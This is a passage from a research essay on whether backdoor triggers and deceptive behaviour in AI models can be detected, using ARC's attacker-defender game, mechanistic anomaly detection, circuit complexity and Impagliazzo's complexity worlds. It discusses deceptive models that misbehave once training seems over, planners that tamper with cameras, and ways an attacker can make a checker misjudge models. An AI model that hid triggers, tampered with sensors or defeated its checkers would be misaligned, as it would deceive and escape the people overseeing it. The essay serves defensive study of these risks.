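That result shows rather little, so they extend the example to a new class in which each function may also make one exception, written openly in its description, of the form "on input x\*, return y". When inputs are uniformly random, the attacker can now always plant a trigger. The defender reads the description and checks whether the suspect input is the exception. The class is still impossible to learn quickly, so this defence beats any method based on learning.

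Christiano and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, but they conjecture that if one-way functions exist, a similar class exists without the imaginary table. They have not found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and they regard finding one as a central challenge. One candidate is the class of polynomial-size logical formulas. These are not efficiently learnable if computing discrete cube roots, a problem in number theory, is hard. Nobody knows yet whether they are efficiently defendable.

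### A detector that reads the mechanism

Decision trees are a more natural example of defence being faster than learning. A decision tree examines one input bit at a time, branching left or right on its value, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The depth of a leaf is the number of different bits examined on the way there. Each examined bit halves the chance that a uniformly random input stays on the path, so the input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

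The defender runs the tree once on the suspect input and raises an alarm if the input reaches a leaf that is too deep. If the tree has 1,000 leaves and the alarm is set for depth 30 or more, a random input causes a false alarm with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, which is less than one in a million.

The alarm also catches triggers. The trees f and f\* disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as x\* in both trees, because they disagree on x\* and each leaf has a fixed answer. These inputs therefore make up at most a fraction ε of the total. An input belongs to this group if it matches x\* on the bits examined along the two paths, so the group's share is at least 2 to the power of minus the sum of the two depths. If ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, the depths must add up to at least 60. The referee drew x\* at random after the attacker had chosen f, so its leaf in f is almost certainly at depth 29 or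 less. Its leaf in f\* must then be at depth 31 or more, which sets off the alarm.

An ε of 2⁻⁶⁰ is about one in 10¹⁸, which is a very strict limit on the attacker. A defender who can accept a 1% error rate could set the alarm at depth 17, and ε would then only have to be below one in ten billion. The voting defence works with much larger ε but needs many samples, whereas the depth check needs none.

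Learning a decision tree takes far longer than running one. Servedio gives n^O(log s) steps as the time needed to learn a tree with s leaves from random examples drawn from an arbitrary distribution. For uniformly random inputs, *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* cites an algorithm that takes n^O(log log n) steps, which is slightly more than polynomial time. Learning takes polynomial time if the learner can choose which inputs to ask about. A defender can do this because they hold the tree and can run it on any input, so retraining and voting would also work here. The depth check takes about as long as running the tree once.

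The check relies on the input bits being independent. If the first 30 bits were always copies of one another, a random input could reach a leaf at depth 30, and so set off the alarm, half the time. The words in a prompt are far from independent, so the method does not carry over directly to language models. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that divide their inputs into regions and give the same answer throughout each one, and perhaps for some other input distributions.

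They call a defence "mechanistic" if, like the depth check, it uses the way the function computes its answer on the suspect input. When an input reaches an unusually deep leaf, its answer comes from a part of the tree that ordinary inputs rarely reach. The depth check is a small example of mechanistic anomaly detection, in a setting where "mechanism" has an obvious meaning.

### Read's formula

The same idea does not work for all logical formulas, which consist of AND and OR gates. The defender could record the pattern of 0s and 1s entering each gate and raise the alarm if any gate receives a pattern that is rare for random inputs, but Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check.

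The original function is simply "xₙ₋₁ AND xₙ". The altered formula computes a running value that starts as x₁. At each step k from 2 to n − 1, it replaces the running value v with

(v OR (xₙ AND xₖ)) AND xₖ.

The final running value is the answer. Multiplying this out shows that the altered formula, like the original, returns 1 if xₙ₋₁ and xₙ are both 1, but it also returns 1 if all of x₁ to xₙ₋₁ are 1. The two functions disagree on only one input, a string of 1s followed by a 0. With 40 bits, that is one input in about a trillion.

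Yet on a random input, every gate receives each of its four possible patterns with probability at least 1/8. When xₙ is 1, which happens half the time, the running value after step k is just xₖ, so the gates receive varied random bits. When xₙ is 0, the running value stays at 1 only as long as every bit so far has been 1. On the trigger it stays at 1 to the end, but every gate still receives a common pattern. The gates that compute "xₙ AND xₖ" receive a 0 and a 1, as they do on a quarter of random inputs, and the other gates receive patterns that are common when xₙ is 1. The trigger is unusual only in combining a running value that is still 1 late in the formula with a last bit of 0, and no single gate receives both.

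Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting the formula before checking it. Once multiplied out, part of the formula computes "x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ₋₁", which is 1 on the trigger and almost never otherwise, so a gate-by-gate check would work. For this formula, the defender could also watch pairs of values from different parts of the computation. Neither method is general, because an attacker could spread the evidence over larger combinations of values, and the defender would need to know which rewriting to use or which combination to watch. A neural network has many more combinations than this formula does.

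### Natural triggers need not be random

ARC developed the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can later act against its developers. In the analogy, D is the training distribution, f is a model that always cooperates, and f\* is a deceptive model that cooperates except on the trigger, an input containing signs that training is over.

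The statistical theorem suggests that detection is possible in principle in this case, because ε is plausibly small enough. ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension, d, is similar to its number of parameters, and that developers use training sets that grow roughly in line with the number of parameters. If ε were large compared with 1/d, the deceptive behaviour would therefore show up repeatedly during training, and training would remove it.

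The constants in the theorem make this less reassuring. Suppose that d equals the number of parameters, that training uses 20 examples per parameter, and that none of them reveals the behaviour. Since n clean tests only rule out failure rates above about 3/n, ε could still be as high as 0.15/d. The error bound of 15dε would then exceed 100%, so the theorem wouldn't guarantee anything better than guessing. By the same reasoning, lowering the bound to 5% would take about 900 examples per parameter. But in practice neural networks learn much better than VC theory predicts, and ARC points out that a defence based on learning would share this advantage.

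A more serious problem is that a natural trigger need not be random. The voting defence succeeds because small batches of random inputs probably miss a randomly chosen trigger, which lets the retrained models behave like the original. A deceptive model instead decides when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. If ordinary training produced that reasoning once, retraining could well produce it again. The retrained models would then misbehave on the same inputs as the suspect model, so the vote would not flag those inputs. Methods that look for a more "normal" nearby function run the same risk, because they may favour deceptive reasoning. ARC worries that planning towards a goal may be a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives.

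Both publications acknowledge this flaw, and ARC proposes changing the rules. The attacker might be allowed to choose any trigger meeting some condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or might have limited computing power. The defender might also receive a record of the attacker's computation, as a stand-in for observing a model's training.

Another possible restriction is that the attacker can alter only the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies attackers who use only the labels of training examples to teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers. A training procedure that picks up the rule from labelled examples is a learning algorithm for that rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover it. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender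 to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew. When recovering the secret meant solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, both stayed at chance. This result doesn't apply to the attacker in ARC's game, who writes the function directly. The defender also needs examples of triggers. Kaneko treats getting them as a separate problem, and an attacker can make it hard by keeping triggers rare. There may be no examples of a natural trigger that nobody has seen.

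Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences, because these don't depend on a retrained model turning out well. If a detector could recognise the part of a model's computation that detects that training is over, it could flag any input that activated that part, even if the trigger wasn't chosen at random. But they know of few examples of such defences beyond the depth check. A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that nobody had managed to turn mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it was "mostly on the back burner" while ARC worked on explaining why models perform well.

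## What if every checkable puzzle is easy to solve?

In Algorithmica, where P equals NP, a checker can find a trigger in any model that has one. Deciding whether any input makes the catastrophe detector C flag the model M is an NP problem, so a fast algorithm can solve it. The bit-by-bit method then finds a trigger if there is one.

An adversary who knows the algorithm, spends years on the design and scrambles the code still cannot prevent this, because the algorithm works on every circuit. If the model misbehaves when given two numbers whose product is a particular 600-digit number, the checker factors that number to find the trigger.

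The same algorithm can certify a model, because if the answer is no, the model has no trigger that C would recognise. A regulator can run the algorithm without needing a proof of safety from the developer. If Algorithmica's fast algorithms are randomised, a run might miss a trigger, but if each run misses with probability at most one half, 40 independent runs all miss with probability below one in a trillion.

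However, the checker needs the model's code. Suppose a company only lets a regulator send inputs and see outputs, and the model misbehaves on one secret 100-bit string. Even if P equals NP, the regulator needs about 2⁹⁹ queries on average to find that string, because computation alone can't reveal what a hidden program does on an untried input. *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious* shows how to reconstruct a hidden circuit in Algorithmica, but the method needs an oracle that answers NP questions about the hidden function.

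### Questions inside questions

Some useful questions about a model go beyond NP. A checker might ask, "Is there a circuit with at most s gates that agrees with M on every input?" This is a Σ₂ᵖ question, because it asks for a choice that works in every case. Adding further layers of "is there" and "for every" gives harder classes, which together form the polynomial hierarchy. If P equals NP, the whole hierarchy collapses into P. Impagliazzo explains why with this same problem of shrinking a circuit, in two steps:

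1. Take the inner question, whether a proposed circuit agrees with M on every input. It is a coNP question, since a single input on which the two differ settles it. In Algorithmica, some fast program V therefore answers it.
2. The full question is now "Is there a circuit with at most s gates that V accepts?" Because V is fast, this is an ordinary NP question, and the fast algorithm for NP finds the circuit.

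Trying different values of s gives the smallest circuit. The same method removes any fixed number of layers, working from the inside out. It would also answer the hardest of Adolfi and colleagues' yes-or-no questions about subnetworks, whether some set of k neurons can reproduce a model's output on all inputs.

Shrinking a model preserves its triggers, because the small circuit must match M's output on those inputs too. But it undoes any scrambling of the code. If the checker always picks the alphabetically first of the smallest circuits, two models with the same behaviour shrink to the same circuit, however differently their builders wrote them.

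The collapse also lets the checker use more complicated definitions of "bad". Suppose a model writes software, and its output is bad if some input would make that software leak a password. No known fast test recognises every such flaw, but in Algorithmica one exists, and the checker can use it as C.

Estimating how often a model fails also becomes easy. Stockmeyer's algorithm for estimating the number of triggers needs an NP oracle, which an ordinary program can replace in Algorithmica. The running time depends on the circuit's size and the required precision, not on how rare the failures are. The algorithm could therefore estimate a failure rate of one in 10³⁰, whereas random testing would have to hit a failure by chance.

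Impagliazzo points out that the same technique gives the probability of an event given observed facts. In Hilton's example of a model that changes its behaviour in 2032, a checker could estimate how many inputs contain convincing evidence of that year, estimate how many of those inputs are triggers, and divide the second estimate by the first. If both estimates are within 1%, the ratio is within about 2%. The checker would need a fast test for "convincing evidence". Exact counting might still be hard, since nobody has shown that P = NP would make #P-complete problems easy.

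### Learning a small circuit from examples

Runtime detection, modelled as the attacker-defender game, also becomes easy. In Algorithmica, there is a fast learner for all polynomial-size circuits, and Christiano and colleagues showed that a fast learner for a class of circuits gives a fast defence for that class.

The proof that such a learner exists is known as the Occam argument, after the principle of preferring simple explanations. *Occam's Razor*, a chapter of Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani's textbook on learning theory, gives the general form. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, credits the result to papers by Blumer and colleagues from 1987 and 1989. Suppose the defender knows that the function has a description of at most 10,000 bits:

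1. The defender draws 700,000 random inputs from the distribution D and labels each one by running the function.
2. The defender searches for any circuit with a description of at most 10,000 bits that reproduces all the labels. Checking a candidate only requires running it on the 700,000 inputs, so this is an NP search problem, which is easy in Algorithmica. At least one solution exists, namely the function itself.
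3. Call a circuit inaccurate if it is wrong on more than 1% of inputs drawn from D. The chance that a particular inaccurate circuit gets all 700,000 labels right is at most 0.99 to the power 700,000, or about 10⁻³⁰⁵⁵.
4. There are only about 10³⁰¹⁰ descriptions of 10,000 bits or fewer. Multiplying the two numbers shows that the chance of even one inaccurate circuit passing is about 10⁻⁴⁵. Whichever circuit the search returns is therefore almost certainly right on at least 99% of new inputs.

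The limit on length is essential because without it a circuit could reproduce the labels by storing every example in a table. With 100-bit inputs, the table would take about 70 million bits. There are so many possible tables of that size that one fits any set of labels, and a table's fit is therefore no evidence that it will predict the next label.

The defender then votes as before, using predictions from circuits learned this way. Algorithmica also lets the defender use small batches. According to Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant observed in 1988 that if fast randomised algorithms solve NP problems, almost every commonly studied class has a fast learner that needs a number of examples proportional only to the class's VC dimension. Smaller batches are less likely to include an altered input, so a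 fast defender in Algorithmica can tolerate almost as many altered inputs as a defender with unlimited time. The two limits differ by at most a logarithmic factor.

Blanc and colleagues prove a converse, that if NP problems have no fast randomised algorithms, then some class of VC dimension 1 has no fast learner whose number of examples depends only on the VC dimension. Each function in their class contains a logical formula and an encoding of its solution, and each useful example reveals the formula and one bit of the encoding. A learner can read the solution off the labels if it has many examples, but otherwise it has to solve the formula. Defence may still be possible outside Algorithmica, because a defender may have methods that don't involve learning.

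Fast learning might be possible even if P ≠ NP. The belief that small circuits have no fast learner is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao show in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* that deriving this assumption from P ≠ NP by any of several standard techniques would either collapse the polynomial hierarchy, which is implausible, or prove that Pessiland is impossible, which would be a major breakthrough.

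Like other defences based on retraining, this one gives less protection against natural triggers, because the search may return another deceptive circuit. A checker with a reliable test for bad outputs could still find the trigger by searching for it directly.

### When polynomial time is too long

All these algorithms run in polynomial time, but that may still be far too long for a model with a trillion weights. An algorithm that solved any NP problem of size n in n² steps would be extraordinarily fast, and the data centre imagined earlier could use it to finish the trigger search in under three hours.

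Finding the smallest equivalent circuit would take far longer. The program V from the first step would take about 10²⁴ steps to run, so the second step would be a puzzle of that size, and solving it would take 10⁴⁸ steps. The same data centre would need about 3 × 10²⁰ years. Each further layer would square the number of steps.

Learning also takes a lot of computation. If each weight takes 16 bits, the Occam bound requires about 10¹⁵ examples to reduce the error to 1%, though far fewer might be enough in practice. A quadratic search through that many examples would take at least 10³⁰ steps, or more than 300 years, and the defender would have to repeat it for every vote. If the algorithm took n¹⁰ steps, even the basic trigger search would be infeasible.

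### What someone must still specify

Impagliazzo imagines that programmers in Algorithmica would only describe the properties of the output they want, and the computer would find it. The hard part for a checker would then be describing what counts as bad behaviour.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, pair a camera-predicting model, like the one in the vault example, with a planner that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of these actions keep people safe, while others tamper with the cameras. Given a fast test for good-looking footage, a checker in Algorithmica could find a plan that passes, keep finding different ones, and estimate how many exist. But they wouldn't know which plans involve tampering, because the test uses only the footage, which can be identical with or without tampering. Composite numbers that pass a common test for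 primes pose a similar problem.

Better search also makes the planner more dangerous. Finding a plan that passes the test is an NP problem, so in Algorithmica the planner always finds one if it exists. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* predicts that if keeping people safe continues to get harder, tampering plans will eventually outnumber good ones. A planner that accepted any passing plan would then usually choose a tampering plan.

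Whether people are really safe becomes an NP question only once someone supplies a fast way to check the answer. The checker could try to learn a test for tampering from labelled examples. If some small circuit can recognise tampering from the model's internal activity, the Occam method would find a good approximation to it, given enough correct labels. But this guarantee only covers inputs from the same distribution as the examples. People can only label tampering they can recognise, so the learned test could fail on the cases that fool them.

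ARC hopes that mechanistic anomaly detection will avoid the need for such labels. It plans to define "explanation" formally, find explanations for a model's important behaviours, and check whether a particular output arises for the reason the explanation gives. ARC considers finding explanations the main technical risk, but notes that a formal definition and a way to verify explanations would make finding them a well-posed search problem. In Algorithmica, that search would be easy if verification were fast and the explanations were not too long.

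ARC's simplest hope is that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model it explains, which would be at most 175 billion for GPT-3, but ARC concedes that this isn't quite plausible. The rules of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, might take only 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity in it might require describing a pattern of 250 cells. An explanation somewhat longer than the model would be no obstacle in Algorithmica, because the search can handle any polynomial length.

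P = NP would not provide the missing definition, though. Without one, it is hard even to look for counterexamples to ARC's hopes, according to ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* With a poor definition, the search would find explanations that satisfied it but missed the tampering.

The other approach is to protect the cameras. ARC considers using many redundant sensors, so that tampering with them all is harder than doing the intended task. Today, a camera can also digitally sign its footage to show that nobody replaced it on the way to the viewer. In Algorithmica anyone could forge that signature, because Impagliazzo's fast algorithms break every code. Trust in the footage would then depend on how well the camera and cable were physically protected.

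## What if hard puzzles exist but are hard to find?

In Heuristica, P differs from NP, but every NP problem is easy on average over every samplable distribution. Trained models form such a distribution, provided that the training data is also gathered efficiently. If the catastrophe detector C is fast and reliable, it follows from the definitions that some fast heuristic can decide, for all but a small fraction of trained models, whether the model has a trigger.

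Finding the trigger takes more work. The bit-by-bit method runs a heuristic on restricted versions of a model, which training does not produce, so a heuristic that works on trained models might fail on them. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe two results that avoid this problem. Ben-David and colleagues showed that if yes-or-no problems in NP are easy on average, the corresponding search problems are too, and Impagliazzo and Levin extended the theory to every samplable distribution.

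A short derivation shows that a checker can also estimate how often a typical model fails. The random choices in Stockmeyer's algorithm do not depend on the NP oracle's earlier answers, so the queries form a samplable distribution and a heuristic can replace the oracle. For a model with a 10,000-bit input, the algorithm makes about 10,000 queries. If the heuristic fails on one query in ten million, all its answers are right at least 99.9% of the time.

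The voting defence against suspicious inputs also works here, at least for typical functions, because the fast learning it relies on requires only that one-way functions do not exist.

### A missed trigger or a "don't know"

Suppose training produces a million models, 100 of them have triggers, and a heuristic is allowed to fail on one model in a thousand, or about 1,000 in total. If the heuristic is error-prone, it may wrongly clear all 100 models with triggers. Even a program that prints "clean" without reading the model meets this standard, because it is wrong about only one model in ten thousand.

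The checker needs an error rate of at most one in 100,000 to be sure of catching at least 90 of the 100. In Heuristica, there are heuristics with any such error rate, and their running time is polynomial in the inverse of that rate. But choosing the rate requires knowing roughly how common triggers are, and nobody knows this for natural triggers.

An errorless heuristic with the original allowance may return "don't know" for up to about 1,000 models, but every model it clears is clean. All 100 models with triggers might be among those 1,000, making one in ten of them dangerous. The developer can discard all 1,000 and lose only 0.1% of the models. A lab that trains a single large model can treat this fraction as a probability over the random choices in the training run. It has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting "don't know" and having to train again, which could be expensive.

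False alarms from an error-prone heuristic are easier to deal with than missed triggers, because the checker can ask for any trigger the heuristic reports and run the model on it. A wrong report that the model is clean gives the checker no such input to test.

A randomised heuristic can err on any run because of unlucky coin flips, so Bogdanov and Trevisan's definition of "errorless" requires only that, on every instance, at most a quarter of runs give a wrong answer. The checker runs the heuristic many times and answers "don't know" if more than a third of the runs do. Otherwise it takes the majority of the remaining answers. With 2,000 runs, the chance of a wrong verdict is below one in a trillion.

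### How long to wait for an answer

An errorless heuristic is closely related to an algorithm that is always right but sometimes slow. Leonid Levin, who founded the theory of average-case complexity in the 1980s, defined what it means for such an algorithm to be fast on average.

Defining a fast algorithm by its average number of steps has a flaw, because the classification can depend on the machine. The earlier algorithm, which takes n² steps on all inputs but one and 2ⁿ on that one, averages about n² + 1 steps, or 10,001 at n = 100. On a machine that squares the number of steps for each input, the average becomes n⁴ + 2ⁿ, or about 10³⁰. The algorithm would then count as slow, although it is still slow on only one input.

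Levin's definition instead limits how many inputs can be slow, and the limit tightens as the running time grows. In Bogdanov and Trevisan's version, an algorithm runs in average polynomial time if there are a polynomial p and a number ε > 0 such that, for every t, at most a fraction p(n)/t^ε of inputs of length n take t or more steps.

The checker can turn such an algorithm into an errorless heuristic by choosing a failure allowance δ, running the algorithm for (p(n)/δ)^(1/ε) steps, and recording "don't know" if it has not finished. It can also convert an errorless heuristic back into such an algorithm by running the heuristic with δ = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on until the heuristic gives a definite answer.

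The exponent 1/ε matters a lot in practice. Suppose the fraction of slow models is at most n/√t, and a model's description is a trillion bits long. On the data centre that performs 10²⁰ operations a second, getting the "don't know" rate down to one in ten would take up to about 12 days per model, and getting it down to one in a thousand would take up to about 300 years.

### Can a checker count on the errorless kind?

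Nobody knows whether error-prone heuristics for all NP problems would guarantee errorless ones. *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity* (Hirahara and Santhanam, 2022) connects this to an older open question, whether NP-complete problems have "instance checkers". An instance checker uses an untrusted solver to settle one instance by also running the solver on other instances and comparing the answers. If the solver is always right, the checker gives the right answer. If the solver is faulty, then with high probability the checker either gives the right answer or reports a fault.

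Such a procedure would turn an error-prone heuristic's silent mistakes into "don't know" answers. If it made 1,000 queries and the heuristic erred on one in a million, at most one instance in a thousand would involve a mistake. Hirahara and Santhanam prove a near-equivalence for procedures that fix all their queries in advance. Roughly, such a procedure can convert error-prone heuristics into errorless ones exactly when NP has a weaker, average-case kind of instance checker.

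They also prove that the two kinds of average-case ease coincide for problems in which every instance, whether the answer is yes or no, has exactly one short proof of its answer. A solver for such a problem can look for the proof and answer "don't know" if it finds none. Trigger search is probably not such a problem, since a clean model may have no short proof that it is clean.

Hirahara and Nanashima (2022), in *Finding Errorless Pessiland in Error-Prone Heuristica*, construct an oracle that makes every NP problem easy on average for error-prone heuristics but leaves some hard for errorless heuristics, even those using circuits of nearly exponential size. Most proof techniques in complexity theory still work when every program can consult the same oracle. Those techniques therefore cannot prove that errorless and error-prone easiness always coincide, because the two differ when programs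 can consult this oracle. As far as anyone knows, a checker might have only error-prone heuristics available.

### Checking costs grow with training costs

Impagliazzo first suggests that Heuristica is the same as Algorithmica for practical purposes, because finding hard problems is itself intractable, so they presumably don't arise in real life. He then gives reasons to doubt this. One is that the time needed to solve a problem in Heuristica may depend on how long the problem took to create, whereas in Algorithmica it depends only on the problem's size.

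The computation needed to check a model can therefore grow with the computation used to train it. Suppose training takes 10²⁶ operations, or about 12 days on the imagined data centre. If checking takes twice as many operations, it finishes in under a month. If it takes the square of the number of training operations, or 10⁵², it needs about 3 × 10²⁴ years. Both are polynomial in the number of training operations, so Heuristica's definition allows either.

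Chen, Hirahara and Vafa suggest a stricter version of Heuristica with explicit time limits. In it, some problems whose solutions can be checked in linear time take noticeably longer than linear time to solve in the worst case. But for every ε > 0, solving them takes only n^(1+ε) steps on average when a linear-time process produces the instances. This definition covers trained models if we pad a model's description until it is as long as its training run. Ignoring constant factors, checking the model above would then take about 1.8 times as much computation as training it if ε = 0.01, and about 400 times as much if ε = 0.1.

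Impagliazzo also warns that solving times can compound. In his example, a problem takes twice as long to solve as to think up, and each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes time T to think up and 2T to solve, the next one has taken 3T to think up, so it takes 6T to solve. The total time roughly triples at each step.

Something similar could happen over generations of AI models. Suppose a lab finds triggers in one model and uses them as training data for its successor. The earlier check is then part of making the successor, so the next check must allow for that time too. If each check takes twice as long as everything before it, the total time triples with each generation and grows about 59,000-fold over ten.

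Using checks only to discard models avoids most of this growth. If at least half of a generation's models pass, discarding the rest at most doubles the probability of any model that remains. The next checker can therefore use a heuristic designed for the process without the discarding step, with at most twice the failure rate. Its running time does not depend on the time spent on earlier checks. This argument is derived from the definition of average-case ease and assumes that the lab uses only the keep-or-discard decision from each check.

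### Most circuits are not the ones a checker cares about

Impagliazzo's other doubt concerns questions inside questions, and his example is again circuit minimisation. In Heuristica, the program V that recognises circuits equivalent to a given model is reliable only on typical circuits. But as Impagliazzo puts it, "you don't really care about most circuits". The checker needs V to work on the smallest ones. Finding those may take exponential time, so there may be no efficient process that produces them, and V may fail on exactly those circuits.

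Searching for a small circuit that V accepts also makes V's mistakes more likely to matter. If V wrongly accepted one in a trillion of the 10³⁰¹⁰ or so circuits with descriptions of 10,000 bits or fewer, about 10²⁹⁹⁸ wrong circuits would pass, and the search might return one of them. The checker could then be studying a small circuit that lacks the original model's trigger.

If V is errorless, the checker can avoid this by accepting only circuits for which V outputs "yes". Any circuit the search returns is then equivalent to the model, but it may not be the smallest such circuit, because V may have output "don't know" on smaller ones.

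The same difficulty affects Adolfi and colleagues' question of whether some set of k neurons reproduces a model's output on all inputs. This question is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Circuit minimisation is too, which is why Impagliazzo called it a central problem to determine whether the whole hierarchy is easy on average if NP is. The same implication is known to hold for worst-case easiness.

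It is still unknown whether average-case ease extends from NP to the rest of the polynomial hierarchy. Impagliazzo, in *Relativized Separations of Worst-Case and Average-Case Complexities for NP* (2011), constructed an oracle relative to which errorless heuristics solve every NP problem on average, but some problem in the second level of the hierarchy is hard on average even for circuits of exponential size. Any proof that average-case ease extends up the hierarchy must therefore use techniques that fail relative to some oracles.

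Later work often starts from the stronger assumption that the entire polynomial hierarchy is easy on average. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether the hierarchy would then also be easy in the worst case. That question is also open. A checker in Heuristica may thus be able to find triggers in most trained models but unable to answer second-level questions about those models' insides.

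### Using a checker to find its own mistakes

An adversary does not have to wait for training to produce a model that defeats the checker. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case, Then It Is Easy*, proved that if P ≠ NP, an efficient procedure can find mistakes made by any given fast algorithm for deciding whether logical formulas are satisfiable. The procedure uses the faulty algorithm, B, to find them:

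1. Build a search program S that uses B. Given a formula, S asks B whether it is satisfiable, and answers "no" if B does. Otherwise, S tries both values of the first variable, asks B about the two resulting formulas, and continues with one that B calls satisfiable. If this leads to a setting of all the variables that makes the formula true, S answers "yes" and prints the setting. If B calls a formula satisfiable but rejects both of the formulas that come from it, B must be wrong about one of the three, and S prints them. If the final setting does not work, S prints the last formula, which B got wrong.
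2. Consider the claim "there is a satisfiable formula of length n for which S does not answer yes". Anyone can check an example by verifying a setting that makes the formula true and then running S. The claim is therefore an NP statement, and a standard translation turns it into a formula φ that is satisfiable exactly when the claim is true. If P ≠ NP, it is true for infinitely many lengths n, since S would otherwise solve satisfiability.
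3. For such an n, run S on φ. If S answers "no", B is wrong about φ. If S prints formulas, B is wrong about at least one of them. If S answers "yes", its setting of the variables describes a satisfiable formula x for which S does not answer yes. Running S on x then gives either a "no", in which case B is wrong about x, or a list of formulas that includes a mistake.

In every case, the procedure ends with at most three formulas, and B is wrong about at least one of them. If B takes nᵃ steps on inputs of length n, the procedure takes about n^(d·a²) steps, where d is a constant.

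The result also applies to models, because the earlier reduction turns any formula into a model that has a trigger exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast checker for models therefore gives a fast algorithm for satisfiability, and when that algorithm is wrong about a formula, the checker is wrong about the corresponding model. An attacker who has the checker's code can build a set of at most three models and know that the checker misjudges at least one of them. Keeping the code secret may not prevent this. Gutfreund and colleagues report that Atserias later proved a version for small circuits in which the attacker only needs to query the algorithm.

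The attack works for infinitely many lengths, but perhaps not for the one the attacker needs. The attacker also may not know which of the models the checker misjudges, or have an input that triggers the bad behaviour. When Gutfreund and colleagues wrote, it was an open problem whether an efficient procedure could always supply a satisfying setting along with the formula.

An errorless checker also greatly limits the attack. It never gives a wrong answer, so it can fail on the attacker's models only by answering "don't know". If the buyer accepts only models that the checker calls "clean", the attacker gains nothing by submitting one of these models.

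This protection must cover models that ordinary training would never produce, but Bogdanov and Trevisan's definition only rules out wrong answers on instances that have some chance of appearing in the chosen distribution. The checker can therefore use a heuristic for a mixture in which half the instances are trained models and half are random strings of the same length, so that every possible model has some chance of appearing. The "don't know" rate on trained models is at most twice the rate on the mixture. An attacker can then produce a model that the checker cannot clear, but not one that it clears wrongly, provided that C is reliable.

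### Who has more time?

An error-prone checker has no such protection. The attack is consistent with problems being easy on average in Heuristica, because that only requires a good heuristic for each samplable distribution, not one heuristic that does well on all of them. Gutfreund and colleagues show that for every heuristic there is a samplable distribution on which it does badly. Their sampler picks at random from at most six formulas that the procedure produces, so a deterministic algorithm errs at least one time in six at infinitely many lengths.

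"Super-Heuristica" is a hypothetical world in which P ≠ NP but a single heuristic does well on every samplable distribution. A theorem proves that no such world can exist, so a checker's heuristic always depends on some assumption about where models come from.

That assumption can be fairly loose. Suppose a regulator does not know how a company trains its models, but can list a million plausible processes. The regulator can choose a heuristic for the mixture formed by picking a process from the list at random. If the heuristic's failure rate on the mixture is one in a billion, its failure rate on any single process is at most one in a thousand. The heuristic needs enough running time for the slowest process on the list and for the very low failure rate.

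Impagliazzo's 2011 paper explains the remaining tension as a contest between a Challenger, who makes problems, and a Solver. In Heuristica, a Solver with polynomially more time than the Challenger usually wins. But if the Solver commits to a fixed algorithm and the Challenger has polynomially more time, the Challenger can find problems that the algorithm fails on.

The time an attacker needs grows quickly with each round. Suppose d = 1 and the formulas are n = 1,000 symbols long. The attacker then needs about n⁴ steps (a trillion) to beat a checker that takes n² steps (a million). If a new checker uses a heuristic that handles this attacker's formulas in n⁵ steps, beating it by the same method would take n²⁵ steps (10⁷⁵), which no computer could perform. The true value of d may be larger, which would make every attack take longer.

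Gutfreund and colleagues also describe a single distribution that defeats every polynomial-time algorithm. Its sampler picks a random program from a slowly growing list, runs it for slightly more than polynomial time and outputs the result. For any algorithm, the program that finds its mistakes eventually appears on the list. The distribution is consistent with Heuristica because its sampler takes more than polynomial time. It also poses little practical danger. If the program that finds a particular checker's mistakes is 1,000 bits long, the list must grow to about 10³⁰¹ programs to include it, and the sampler would almost never pick it.

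Ordinary training is much less threatening than an attacker because it is not designed to find the checker's mistakes. But a developer might run the checker during training and reward models that pass. Training then includes many runs of the checker, much as Gutfreund and colleagues' sampler runs the algorithm it defeats. Training now has more time than the checker, so average-case ease of NP no longer guarantees that this checker will do well on the resulting models. To regain the guarantee, the developer would need a separate checker that plays no part in training. Its time limit would have to be polynomial in the running time of the whole training process, including every run of the first checker.

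## What if hard puzzles abound but nobody can make one with a known answer?

In Pessiland, some efficient process produces NP problems that are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist. A checker there can usually recover a trigger that an efficient attacker planted, but ordinary training might leave triggers that nobody can find.

The checker's main tool is an inverter. For any efficient function f and typical input x, the inverter can find an x′ with f(x′) = f(x), given only f(x). Impagliazzo says that in Pessiland this takes roughly as long as computing f.

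### Recovering a planted trigger

Impagliazzo used inverters to show that Grouse cannot produce hard puzzles along with their answers. A short derivation extends the argument to models. Suppose an attacker has a planting process, a program that reads random bits r and outputs a model M with a working trigger x\*. The attacker releases M and keeps x\* secret. The checker inverts the function that maps r to M alone, which gives bits r′ that also lead to M. The checker then runs the planting process on r′, and the process outputs M again with a trigger x′.

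The process only outputs working triggers, so x′ works even if it differs from x\*. The checker does not need the catastrophe detector C to find x′. If the attacker's trigger makes a model predict fake footage of a diamond, the checker finds an input that does the same, even though the footage looks perfect.

For example, an attacker might pick a secret string of 1,000 bits and write thousands of conditions that it meets, each involving three of its bits. The model misbehaves on any input that meets every condition. The inverter takes the conditions and returns a string that could have been the secret, so that string meets them all.

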